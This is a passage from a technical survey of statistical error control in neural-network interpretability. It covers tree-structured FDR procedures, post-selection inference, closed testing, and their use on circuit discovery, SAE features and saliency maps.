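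With Simes' rule and equal limits, the procedure controls false discoveries at every level if the leaves are positively dependent. The 2017 preprint and its published version, *Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021), both prove this. The preprint also gives a version of the procedure that works under any dependence. It divides q by a sum of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, as Benjamini and Yekutieli did for a single family.

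### Overlapping groups and sites with two parents

Some useful groupings don't form a tree. Kramár and colleagues counted each neuron at each token position as a separate site. One could group these sites by neuron or by position, but neither grouping fits inside the other.

Running a separate Benjamini-Hochberg test for each grouping can produce contradictions. Barber and Ramdas give an example with 20 p-values in four groups and an FDR limit of 20%. One group passed although none of its p-values did, and one p-value passed although its group failed. Dropping the conflicting results would make the report consistent but remove the FDR guarantee, because reporting fewer discoveries than Benjamini-Hochberg allows can raise the FDR.

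Their *p-filter* sets the thresholds together. It reports a site only if its group passes in every grouping. For a grouping with G groups and a threshold t, at most about G × t inactive groups should pass by chance, so the procedure looks for the highest thresholds at which

G × t / (number of groups reported) ≤ q

holds for every grouping at once. This limits the FDR in each grouping if the p-values are positively dependent. The p-filter needs all the p-values from the start, so it can't save any interventions. It can also be slow. In a genetic simulation by Bogomolov and colleagues with nearly 11 million p-values, it did not finish within 24 hours.

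An edge in a circuit connects two components, and a researcher might want to test it only if both have passed. The edge then has two parents. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for such graphs, as long as following the arrows from parent to child never leads back to the start. It uses the same threshold formula as Lynch and Guo but divides each site's count equally among its parents, so an edge counts as half a leaf for each of its two components. On a tree, the two procedures are identical.

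Ramdas and colleagues proved that DAGGER limits the FDR under positive dependence and, if its thresholds are lowered, under any dependence. They also found it more powerful than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, despite being more restricted, on a graph with 100 coarse and 100 fine sites. The coarse effects were much stronger, so early discoveries raised the thresholds for later tests. Guo, Lynch and Romano (2018) proposed another FDR procedure for graphs of this kind.

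### One set of p-values, three procedures

The invented results below are for 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Layer" here means only the attention heads, without the MLP. The layer p-values come from Simes' rule.

| Layer | Smallest p-values among its heads | p-value of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.002, 0.011, 0.03 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0003, 0.003, 0.009, 0.024 | 0.0036 |
| 7 | 0.0012, 0.014 | 0.0144 |
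| 3 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| The other eight | None below 0.03 | All above 0.3 |

The remaining heads in the first four layers all have p-values above 0.1. The procedures control different error rates, each at 10%.

With Meinshausen's procedure, a layer passes if its p-value is at most 0.1/12, or 0.0083, and layers 9 and 10 do. A head passes if its p-value is at most 0.1/144, or 0.0007, and three heads do.

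With Lynch and Guo's procedure for positive dependence, the same two layers pass. The third layer would need a p-value of at most 0.0096 to pass. The search then finds five heads, which together with the two layers makes seven discoveries, so the threshold for a head is seven times Meinshausen's, or 0.0049.

With Benjamini and Bogomolov's procedure, the researcher first applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the 12 layers. The first four limits are 0.0083, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.033, and layers 9, 10 and 7 pass. Since 3 of the 12 layers passed, the researcher tests the heads within each of those layers at level 0.1 × 3/12, or 0.025. Inside layer 9, the limits start at 0.0021, 0.0042, 0.0063 and 0.0083, so three heads pass. Two heads pass in layer 10 and one in layer 7.

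The last column of the next table uses the version of each procedure that is valid under any dependence. The layer p-values don't change, because Simes' rule gave 12 times the smallest p-value in each of the four layers, a value that is valid under any dependence.

| Procedure | What it limits to 10% | Reported under positive dependence | Reported under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg on all 144 heads | FDR among heads | 7 heads | 1 head |
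| Meinshausen | Probability of any false discovery | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads |
| Lynch and Guo | FDR among layers and heads together | 2 layers, 5 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads |
| Benjamini and Bogomolov, or TreeBH | Average FDP over the selected layers | 3 layers, 6 heads | 2 layers, 2 heads |

The FDR procedures report more heads only when the researcher can assume positive dependence. Without that assumption, Meinshausen's procedure reports at least as much as any of the others, even though its error guarantee is the strictest. This won't hold in every search. Many strong effects would favour the FDR procedures, because their thresholds rise with the number of discoveries.

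Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg reports the most heads under positive dependence, including the one in layer 3. Suppose every head in layer 3 is inactive and the other six reported heads are active. Then one of the seven reported heads is a false discovery (14%), and so is one of the four layers that contain them (25%). A few false heads can raise the share of false discoveries more among layers than among heads, because false heads tend to be scattered across layers while true ones are often concentrated in a few. The p-filter, with a limit of 10% for both layers and heads, leaves out layer 3 and reports the same three layers and six heads as Benjamini and Bogomolov's procedure.

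Tree procedures can also miss weak signals. One head in layer 7 has a p-value of 0.0012, which is low enough for ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, but two of the tree procedures never test it because layer 7 fails its own test. *More Specific Signal Detection in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes the same problem with its own two-stage method.

A tree improves a search only if the active sites are concentrated in a few branches. If a behaviour depends on one head in each of ten layers, for example, layer tests will exclude very little. Bichat and colleagues tested tree-based methods on microbe data, using trees based on evolutionary history or on correlations. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg detected more than these methods on simulated data, and none of them did significantly better on real data.

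### What "FDR 10%" refers to

An FDR of 10% can mean several things in a tree. Suppose a search reports 10 layers, all of them active, and 10 heads in six of those layers. Two of the heads are false discoveries, and both are in the same layer as two correctly reported heads.

| What counts as a finding | False findings | FDP |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported layer and head (whole tree) | 2 of 20 | 10% |
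| Layers only (one level) | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Heads only (one level) | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| The finest findings: all 10 heads, plus the four layers with no reported head | 2 of 14 | 14% |
| Average over the 10 selected layers | One layer at 50%, nine at 0% | 5% |

The FDR is the expected value of one of these proportions, so a procedure that limits one of them to 10% may allow much more in another. The whole-tree rate is the easiest to misread because layers are usually easier to identify than heads, and each correct layer allows more false heads within the same limit. In a small example by Lynch and Guo with seven sites and four leaves, the threshold for a leaf can reach 1.75α, which is looser than an uncorrected test, once everything above and beside it has passed. The average over selected layers depends on where the errors fall. If each false head had been the only one reported in its layer,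 the average would have been 20% instead of 5%.

In deeper trees, the average gives branches different weights. Bogomolov and colleagues describe a four-level tree with seven findings at the finest level, three of them false, so the ordinary proportion of false findings is 3/7, or 43%. Calculating the proportion in each family and then averaging up the tree one level at a time gives 17/48, or 35%. Two families each had one false finding out of two, but one counted four times as much as the other because fewer sites had passed in its part of the tree.

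A researcher who has controlled one of these rates can't switch to another by removing findings afterwards. Suppose Benjamini-Hochberg reports 20 heads, of which two are false. If the researcher discards 12 true ones as redundant, the remaining eight have an FDP of 25%. Kadir and colleagues filtered heads in a similar way when they dropped those that also affected control tasks. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) offers a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows for a filter if the researcher specifies it in advance.

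### When a layer and its heads disagree

Much of this work assumes that a parent is inactive exactly when all its children are. Whether this is true in a neural network depends on how the researcher tests the parent.

If the layer's p-value is calculated from the p-values of its heads, as in Simes' rule, the assumption is true by definition. But the researcher has to test every head before testing the layer, so using the tree doesn't reduce the number of interventions.

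The alternative is to patch all the heads in the layer at once. This takes only one test, but the hypothesis is now about the heads' joint effect. As in any pool, opposite effects can cancel, so an inactive layer can contain active heads. Two heads that back each other up can also make a layer active although neither has an effect alone. The assumption can fail even when effects add up. With a threshold of 0.1 logits, 12 heads with effects of 0.05 each are all inactive, but their layer has an effect of 0.6 and is active.

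When an inactive layer contains active heads, the search stops too early and misses them, but it reports nothing false. When an active layer contains only inactive heads, the layer is a correct finding, but any head reported inside it is false. The procedures still limit how often this happens, but a researcher loses that protection by assuming that the layer must contain an active head and relaxing the threshold until one passes.

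The joint test also cannot support the claim that at least one head in the layer matters by itself. In the example with 12 small effects, that claim is false, but with enough prompts the layer would pass the test almost every time. The error rate for the claim would then be close to 100%, even though the test used the 0.05 level.

Some of the guarantees survive without the assumption:

| Procedure | Permitted dependence | Does the guarantee need the assumption? |
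|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen | Any | No |
| Lynch and Guo, and DAGGER | Positive, or any with lower thresholds | No |
| TreeBH, finest level | Positive | No, but the layer's p-value must come from its heads |
| TreeBH, all levels | Positive | Yes |
| p-filter | Positive | Yes, and it is true by definition |

Meinshausen's guarantee holds even if there are active sites below an inactive one, because its proof considers only the topmost inactive site on each path. Ramdas and colleagues state that a parent in DAGGER can be a hypothesis unrelated to its children. Their results allow this when all the p-values are positively dependent and, with lower thresholds, under any dependence. Their results for parent p-values calculated from the leaves do require the assumption that every site below an inactive site is also inactive. Lynch and Guo's proofs don't use this assumption.

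Patching the whole layer violates TreeBH's condition in the third row, because the layer's p-value then comes from a separate measurement. In a tree with two levels, the version of TreeBH that allows any dependence avoids this problem. With 144 heads divided equally among layers, each inactive head adds at most q/144 to the expected average FDP, whether or not its layer is active, so the total can't exceed q.

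Positive dependence may be the harder condition to satisfy. Ramdas and colleagues explain that, for one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it requires that no inactive site's statistic be negatively correlated with any other. Two heads that offset each other from prompt to prompt would violate this. Bogomolov and colleagues expect TreeBH to work without the stricter correction under many kinds of dependence, partly because it did well in simulations based on real genetic data. Those simulations are limited evidence for neural networks, because heads that compensate for one another may behave differently from genes. Until someone runs similar tests on networks with planted circuits, Meinshausen's procedure and the versions that are valid under any dependence are the safer choices.

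These top-down procedures can't find active heads whose effects cancel within a layer. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* (2019) proposes starting at the leaves instead. Such a search doesn't require the layer to pass a test first, but it has to test every head.

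## Valid tests after the data have chosen the site

The procedures for testing on a tree follow rules that the researcher fixes before seeing any results. Many searches are less formal. A researcher scores every head, picks the ones that stand out, and calculates a p-value for each from the same prompts. That p-value is too low because the calculation assumes the researcher chose the head in advance.

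### The best of many inactive heads

Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects some behaviour, and a researcher measures each head's average effect on 200 prompts. If each head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.035. If the averages are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest will on average lie about 2.6 standard errors above zero, at 0.09 logits, and an ordinary one-sided test would give that head a p-value of about 0.005. Among 36,864 MLP neurons with no effect, the highest average would be about 4.2 standard errors above zero, with an ordinary p-value near 0.00001. Positive correlation between the sites would lower these maxima somewhat.

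Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it by picking the highest of many estimates and calculating an ordinary 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. The interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of simulations when no candidate had any effect, 77.9% with a medium effect, and 88.8% with a strong one. The bias is worst when the true effects are small. A head with a very strong effect would have the highest estimate in almost any sample, so choosing it hardly distorts the estimate.

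A Bonferroni correction makes the winner's p-value valid if it covers all 144 heads in the search, not just those that looked promising. It doesn't remove the bias from the estimate. Neufeld and colleagues also simulated a search in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni's wider intervals contained the winner's true effect 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% on average when the search wrongly picked an inactive candidate. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer methods with a *conditional* guarantee, which holds whichever candidate wins, though they accept that it can be so strict that a test detects almost nothing.

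### Searching and testing on different prompts

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts into a search set and a test set. The researcher can do anything with the search set, including trying several metrics and looking at plots, but has to settle on a few heads and one analysis before opening the test set. An ordinary test is then valid, with a correction only for the number of heads tested. The researcher doesn't have to describe the search mathematically, which is a great advantage when the search has several stages and involves some human judgment.

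Halving a fixed dataset widens confidence intervals by a factor of √2, or about 41%. In a patching experiment, though, prompts are often easy to generate, and running the model takes most of the resources. The table compares three designs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The null hypothesis is an effect of zero, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Design | Patched runs | Smallest estimate that passes |
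|---|---|---|
| Test all 144 heads on 400 prompts, each at 0.05/144 | 57,600 | 0.085 logits |
| Choose five heads on 200 prompts, test them on 200 others at 0.05/5 | 29,800 | 0.082 logits |
| Choose five heads on 200 prompts, test them on 5,760 others at 0.05/5 | 57,600 | 0.015 logits |

The third design uses the same number of runs as the first but can detect a much smaller effect, because it devotes half of its runs to only five heads. This helps only if the active heads are among those five. The search would usually miss a head with a true effect of 0.015 logits, because that head's search score would be, on average, less than half a standard error above an inactive head's.

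Splitting works only if the researcher does it once. Trying new splits until a head passes is another selection, and so is adding test prompts until the result is significant, unless the researcher uses a sequential test designed for this. The search and test sets must also be independent. If a sentence about Mary and John is in the search set and an altered version of it is in the test set, the test partly repeats the search.

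### Splitting each estimate with noise

Some datasets are too small to divide. One of Yan and colleagues' datasets had only 44 examples. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, describe a way to split a single observation by adding random noise. Let X be a head's estimated effect, normally distributed with a known standard error. The researcher draws a random number Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard error, and calculates

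search score = X + Z, and test score = X − Z.

These two scores are independent, although both come from the same prompts. If the estimate is 0.09 logits with a standard error of 0.035, and Z is 0.02, the search score is 0.11 and the test score is 0.07. The researcher ranks the heads by their search scores, then tests the top-ranked heads using their test scores.

Each score has a standard error of 0.05, the same as a score computed from half of the prompts. More generally, the researcher can use X + τZ for the search and X − Z/τ for the test, where a larger τ leaves more information for the test. As *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) points out, when the two parts are independent, their information adds up to that of the original observation. Fission therefore loses about as much precision as splitting, but every prompt contributes to both stages.

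The method needs a known family of distributions and, here, a known standard error. An average over many prompts is roughly normal, but with 44 examples both the normality and the standard error are uncertain. Scores for heads tested on the same prompts are correlated, and the added noise must have the same correlations. Otherwise, one head's search score can carry information about another's test score. Matching the correlations for 144 heads requires estimating 10,440 variances and covariances. The search must use only the noisy scores, because going back to the model's activations on the same prompts would use the information that the noise was supposed to hide. When a researcher can generate new prompts, splitting the prompts between search and testing is easier and safer.

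### Correcting the p-value for the selection

*Conditional selective inference* uses all the data for both the search and the test, and adjusts the p-value to account for the search. An ordinary p-value compares a head's score with every score an inactive head could have, while a conditional p-value uses only those scores that would have led the researcher to select the same head.

Suppose the researcher always tests the head with the highest score, the scores are independent, and the runner-up has a score of c standard errors. The winner must then have scored above c. If the winner is inactive, its score follows a normal distribution with everything below c cut off, known as a *truncated normal* distribution. For a winning score of z, the p-value is

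p = P(N > z) / P(N > c),

where N is a standard normal variable. The table gives some examples for 144 heads.

| Best head | Runner-up | Ordinary p-value | Bonferroni (× 144) | Conditional p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0013 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.0000034 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.0000034 | 0.0005 | 0.63 |

In the last row, both heads are almost certainly active, but the conditional test gives no significant result because a score of 4.5 is unremarkable for a winner that had to beat 4.4. If the researcher had decided in advance to test the top two heads, the limit for each would have been the third-highest score, and both could have passed. Deciding to test two heads after seeing the scores would be another selection.

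Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, worked this out for a wide class of selection rules. Their main example is the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so selects the variables that remain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Write the selection as a list of linear inequalities in the data. "Head A scored higher than head B" is one.
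2. Separate the data into the estimate of interest and a remainder that is statistically independent of it.
3. Hold the remainder fixed. The inequalities then reduce to a lower and an upper limit for the estimate.
4. Calculate the p-value from a normal distribution truncated at those limits.

The second step works with correlated estimates if the researcher knows the correlations. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) applies the same argument to methods that select variables in sequence. A greedy search for attention heads is also sequential, but each step patches a new combination of heads, so the search's selection rule would need a separate derivation.

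Lee and colleagues tried their method on a diabetes dataset in which the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones, while intervals from data splitting were √2 times as wide. One variable that looked significant in the ordinary analysis was no longer significant with either method. Conditional intervals become very wide when an estimate lies close to the cutoff for selection, because many true effects could have produced it.

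The main obstacle to using this method in a circuit search is writing the selection rule as inequalities. This is easy for a ranking of average effects but difficult for a search that combines gradient estimates, several filters and a researcher's impression of a plot.

### Tests of image regions

Researchers have applied conditional tests to deep networks, mainly to check the parts of an image that a network responds to. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) uses *saliency maps*, which score how much each part of an image contributes to a classifier's decision. It tests whether the pixels that score above a threshold differ in average brightness from the same pixels in a reference image. The test assumes that each image is an unknown true signal plus normally distributed noise of known variance.

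To calculate the p-value, the test varies the image along one line, making the selected region brighter or darker relative to the reference, and finds every point at which the saliency map would select the same region. These points give the limits of the truncated distribution. The calculation is exact for networks built from piecewise linear operations, because their output changes in straight segments along the line.

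Miwa and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on pure noise at each of four image sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The conditional test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not. On images with a real signal, the conditional test detected the signal more often than the other valid methods they compared, and a Bonferroni correction detected it least often. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, so the Bonferroni threshold for 256 pixels is a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

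*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to attention maps in vision transformers. These networks are not piecewise linear, so the researchers search the line with a grid that becomes finer where the selection might change. They illustrate the test with two brain scans, one with a tumour and one without. The ordinary p-value was 0.000 for both scans, but the conditional p-value was 0.000 for the scan with the tumour and 0.801 for the scan without one.

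Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) released the method as a software package, *si4onnx*, and tested it on 500 noise images for each of three kinds of network. The conditional p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be when there is no signal. The computation can be slow because its running time in theory grows exponentially with the number of neurons, although the researchers say the growth is less steep in practice. Conditioning on more than the selected region, such as on which neurons are on, makes the computation faster but reduces the power of the test. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, instead calculate upper and lower limits for the p-value during the search and stop once both are on the same side of 0.05.

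These methods all test regions of the input rather than circuits, and their null hypotheses are about pixel brightness. A region could be unusually bright without influencing the network's answer. The methods' error rates also depend on the assumed image noise, which has no obvious equivalent in text because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens. In a test of attention heads, the randomness would have to come from the choice of prompts. The mathematics could probably be adapted to a simple ranking of heads, but adapting it to a whole circuit search would be much harder.

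### Choosing any set and bounding its errors

With *closed testing*, the researcher doesn't need to follow a selection rule at all. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed that it can give a lower limit on the number of active sites in any set, even if the researcher picks the set after studying all the results. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) divides the procedure into three steps, which for attention heads are:

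1. For every possible group of heads, test at level α the hypothesis that all of them are inactive.
2. Reject a group only if its own test and the tests of all larger groups containing it are significant.
3. For any set the researcher wants to report, find the largest group inside it that step 2 did not reject. At most that many heads in the set are inactive.

Goeman and Solari give an example with four p-values, which could belong to four heads: 0.051 for A, 0.064 for B, 0.097 for C and 0.108 for D. All are above 0.05, so no head is significant at that level under Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. To test groups of heads, they use Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the heads in a group and compares the total with a threshold that depends on the group's size.

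| Group | Total | Limit at 0.05 | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the strongest single head | 5.95 | 5.99 | No |
| A and B | 11.45 | 9.49 | Yes |
| A and C | 10.62 | 9.49 | Yes |
| A and D | 10.40 | 9.49 | Yes |
| B and C | 10.16 | 9.49 | Yes |
| B and D | 9.95 | 9.49 | Yes |
| C and D | 9.12 | 9.49 | No |
| B, C and D, the weakest group of three | 14.62 | 12.59 | Yes |
| All four | 20.57 | 15.51 | Yes |

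Suppose the researcher reports A, B and C. For every pair among them, the test rejects the hypothesis that both heads are inactive, so at most one of the three can be inactive. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least two of them are active, but can't say which two. For all four heads, the lower bound on the number of active heads is also two, because C and D could both be inactive. For C and D alone, it is zero.

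All these statements hold at the same time because they depend on a single test, the one for the group of all heads that really are inactive. That test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't reject, step 2 can't reject any smaller group of inactive heads either, so every limit is correct. The researcher can then choose whichever set seems most interesting. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) adds that the guarantee also covers reports of several sets. Brain-imaging researchers use the method to make such statements about regions of a brain map.

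The four-head example is unusually favourable because Fisher's method assumes that the p-values of inactive heads are independent, which is unlikely if the heads are tested on the same prompts. Simes' rule also works under positive dependence, but with these four p-values it rejects no group, so the lower limit would be zero for every set.

Simes' rule does better with the 144 invented p-values used earlier to compare tree procedures. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% reported seven heads. Closed testing with Simes' rule gives 90% confidence that at least three of the seven are active, so up to four (57%) could be false. This is compatible with the FDR of 10%, which is an average over many searches, because closed testing limits the false discovery proportion in this one. If the researcher now decides to report only the three heads in layer 9, at least two of them are active, with the same 90% confidence.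 For the two reported heads in layers 7 and 3, the lower limit is zero.

The freedom to choose after seeing the data weakens what closed testing can guarantee. In one of Goeman and Solari's examples, a standard regression procedure chose four of ten body measurements to predict men's weight. Closed testing could guarantee only that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named the same four in advance, it could have guaranteed at least two. Closed testing can also be weak at identifying single sites. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) describes an analysis of 7,129 tests in which closed testing with Fisher's method found none individually significant. For one site to pass, every group containing it must also pass, including groups where thousands of unremarkable results outweigh its strong one.

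Four heads form 15 groups, but 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³. Goeman and Solari say that testing every group becomes impractical beyond 20 to 30 hypotheses. Larger searches therefore need tests with mathematical shortcuts, which exist for both Fisher's method and Simes' rule. These tests must also combine the results for individual heads, since patching a whole group at once would test only the group's joint effect.

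### Does verification remove false positives?

Kramár and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each site, then patch the sites with the highest estimates to measure the effect exactly. They argue that false positives are usually not a big problem because these errors are "simply revealed during verification".

This is mostly right for the claims they make. Many of their experiments use a single pair of prompts, and exact patching gives the true effect of a site on that pair. If the gradient estimate was too high, patching corrects it. One of their larger experiments uses 120 pairs, which cover every way to fill three roles in a sentence from six names. If the claim concerns only those 120 pairs, patching all of them leaves no sampling error and therefore no winner's curse.

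The argument fails when the researcher verifies a site on the same small sample of prompts used to choose it but makes a claim about a wider population. In the example with 144 inactive heads, the best head had an average effect of 0.09 logits on 200 prompts. That measurement is exact for those prompts, so patching the head on them again would give 0.09 every time. But the head was selected partly because its effect happened to be high on them, and its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

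Kramár and colleagues noticed a few sites that responded only to one particular name. Suppose such a site changes the output by 0.6 logits when the answer is "Michael" and has no effect otherwise. With six equally common names, its average effect is 0.1 logits. With 100, it is 0.006. Exact patching on the six-name prompts would confirm the 0.1 figure, but reporting that as the site's effect on sentences with names in general would be a mistake. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other prompts, and they did not measure how common false positives were.

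Verifying sites on fresh prompts removes the selection bias, but the researcher still has to correct for the number of sites verified. If the 1,024 highest-ranked sites were all inactive, about 51 would pass a test at the 0.05 level.

### Many prompts from one template

Testing on a held-out random half of the prompts supports claims only about prompts of the same kind. If all the prompts come from one template, both halves share its wording and structure, so a head that responds to something specific to that template will do well on both.

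Selection makes this problem worse. Suppose each head's average effect over all templates is zero, but its effect in any one template varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. The highest of 144 heads in a single template would then have an effect of about 0.5 logits, just as the highest of 144 noisy estimates lies 2.6 standard errors above zero. This effect is real within the template, so it will appear again in the test half, however many prompts the researcher uses. The test correctly confirms the effect in that template, but the same head would on average have no effect in a new one.

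The uncertainty of a claim about templates in general has two parts. If a researcher samples T templates and N prompts in total, divided equally among them, the standard error of a head's average effect is

√(variance between templates / T + variance within templates / N).

Adding prompts from the same template reduces only the uncertainty due to variation within that template. A researcher who uses one template can't estimate how much results vary between kinds of prompt. That variation can be large. For example, the non-linear mapping failed on new names, and a neuron-based detector failed on independent records.

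The remedy is to split by template, so that no template used in the search appears in the test. Wang and colleagues had 15 templates for indirect object identification, so a researcher could search with eight and test with the other seven. With the standard deviation of 0.2 logits between templates, the standard error of the test would be at least 0.076 logits, even with unlimited prompts. For a single head chosen before the test, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level that treats each template's average as one observation would be significant only if the average effect were about 0.15 logits or more. The result would still apply only to templates like those 15, and a claim about natural text would need test sentences sampled from natural text.

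## Error-controlled tests already applied to neural networks

A few researchers have tested the internals or behaviour of trained networks with formal methods that control the error rate. Each guarantee covers only the null hypothesis the researchers chose, and rejecting that hypothesis sometimes means something very different from what a reader would conclude.

### Testing six published circuits

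Shi and colleagues, who defined the random-circuit null, also tested six circuits that others had described. Two were in networks built with Tracr, so the correct circuits were known. Two were in GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification and one for "greater-than", the task of completing a range of years with a later year. The last two were in very small transformers, one for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and one for filling in the next variable name in a Python docstring.

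They applied three strict tests. A circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit scores higher than the full model between 40% and 60% of the time.
- *Independence*: once the circuit has been removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing at least 90% of edges that are presumed useless.

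| Circuit | Prompts where the circuit outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | None (identical output) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text says the circuit is minimal, while an appendix says fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from useless ones. The Tracr circuits pass the equivalence test by design, because the test can't handle exact ties.

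Passing a test is weak evidence, because a test with too little data also fails to reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test on 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real flaw.

The minimality test comes closest to a search for false discoveries among edges. Nobody knows in advance which edges of a circuit are useless, so the researchers added useless edges for comparison. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the edges this introduced, and recorded how much the score changed. They did this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 times for the others, then compared each of the circuit's own edges with the added ones. Because they tested every edge, they applied a Bonferroni correction.

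The null hypothesis is that an edge matters, so a false rejection means calling a useful edge useless. This correction keeps the probability of any such mistake below 5%, but it doesn't limit how many useless edges stay in the circuit, which is the error that matters in a search. A useless edge that behaves just like the reference edges has about a one-in-ten chance of landing among their top 10%, and would then count as necessary. The correction also makes little difference here. With 10,000 reference edges, an uncorrected test calls an edge useless if it beats fewer than about 89.5% of them, and correcting for 1,000 edges lowers that figure to about 88.8%. The p-values reflect only the random choice of reference edges, because the prompts stay the same.

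The researchers then deleted edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. These percentages are not quite false discovery proportions, because edges can back each other up or cancel out. Faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges from the indirect-object circuit, and Shi and colleagues connect this with heads that push towards the wrong name. Still, many edges in the greater-than circuit are clearly unnecessary.

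Both circuits easily passed the more lenient test against random circuits. They were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because even a random selection that large usually leaves out something essential. The greater-than circuit therefore shows, on a real model, that a circuit can pass this test even when half its edges are dispensable.

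Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less informative. Replacing the signals in either GPT-2 circuit with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing them throughout the whole model. The researchers concluded that such damage can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

### Knockoff copies of SAE features

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a variable, generated without looking at the outcome, that has the same statistical relationships with the other variables as the original. If the original predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, there is no reason to think the original matters. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative in sentiment.

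1. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff of each one.
3. Train a single classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a lasso penalty.
4. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

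The null hypothesis for a feature is that it adds no information about sentiment once the other 511 are known. A null feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many null features lie above t by chance. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, or the ratio would have exceeded 0.1.

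This procedure controls the FDR without p-values, provided that swapping any feature with its knockoff copy leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same estimated covariances as the features, but SAE activations are not normally distributed. One of the top three selected features was active on only 5.2% of sentences and zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy of it would almost never be zero and would often be negative, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The procedure might still control the FDR despite this mismatch, but Enkhbayar did not test whether it does. One way to test this would be to create artificial labels that depend on a known subset of the features, then count how many other features the procedure selects.

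The initial filter ignores the labels, so the guarantee still holds, but it covers only the 512 features that passed. The other 32,256 features, 98% of the total, were never tested, and they include most of the rarely active ones. A selected feature could also be a proxy for a discarded one, since the null hypothesis accounts only for the other 511 features that passed.

The selected features are associated with labels people gave the reviews. Enkhbayar did not check whether changing a feature changed the model's output, and accepts that an associated feature may not be causally important. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small would probably pass a similar test, although removing it did not improve the model's answers.

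The test can't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that about 75% of the examined features are noise or spurious correlations. A feature may go unselected because its effect is weak or because it duplicates the information in another feature. Strong correlations also force this kind of knockoff to resemble its original closely, which makes real features harder to detect. The reported statistics suggest a lower figure. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features and zero or negative for 180. If null features are equally likely to have positive or negative W, no more than about 360 features should be null, so at least 152, or 30%, have some signal. The true number could be much higher, because features with weak signals will also have negative W fairly often.

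### A tree procedure on a DNA model

Researchers have run a tree procedure on a network's internals at least once. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) presents CUTTIE, a method that uses Meinshausen's thresholds to control the FWER. The researchers applied it to a convolutional network that predicts, from a zebrafish DNA sequence, how accessible that DNA is in 12 cell types. No one seems to have published a comparable search that examines a language model or uses patching.

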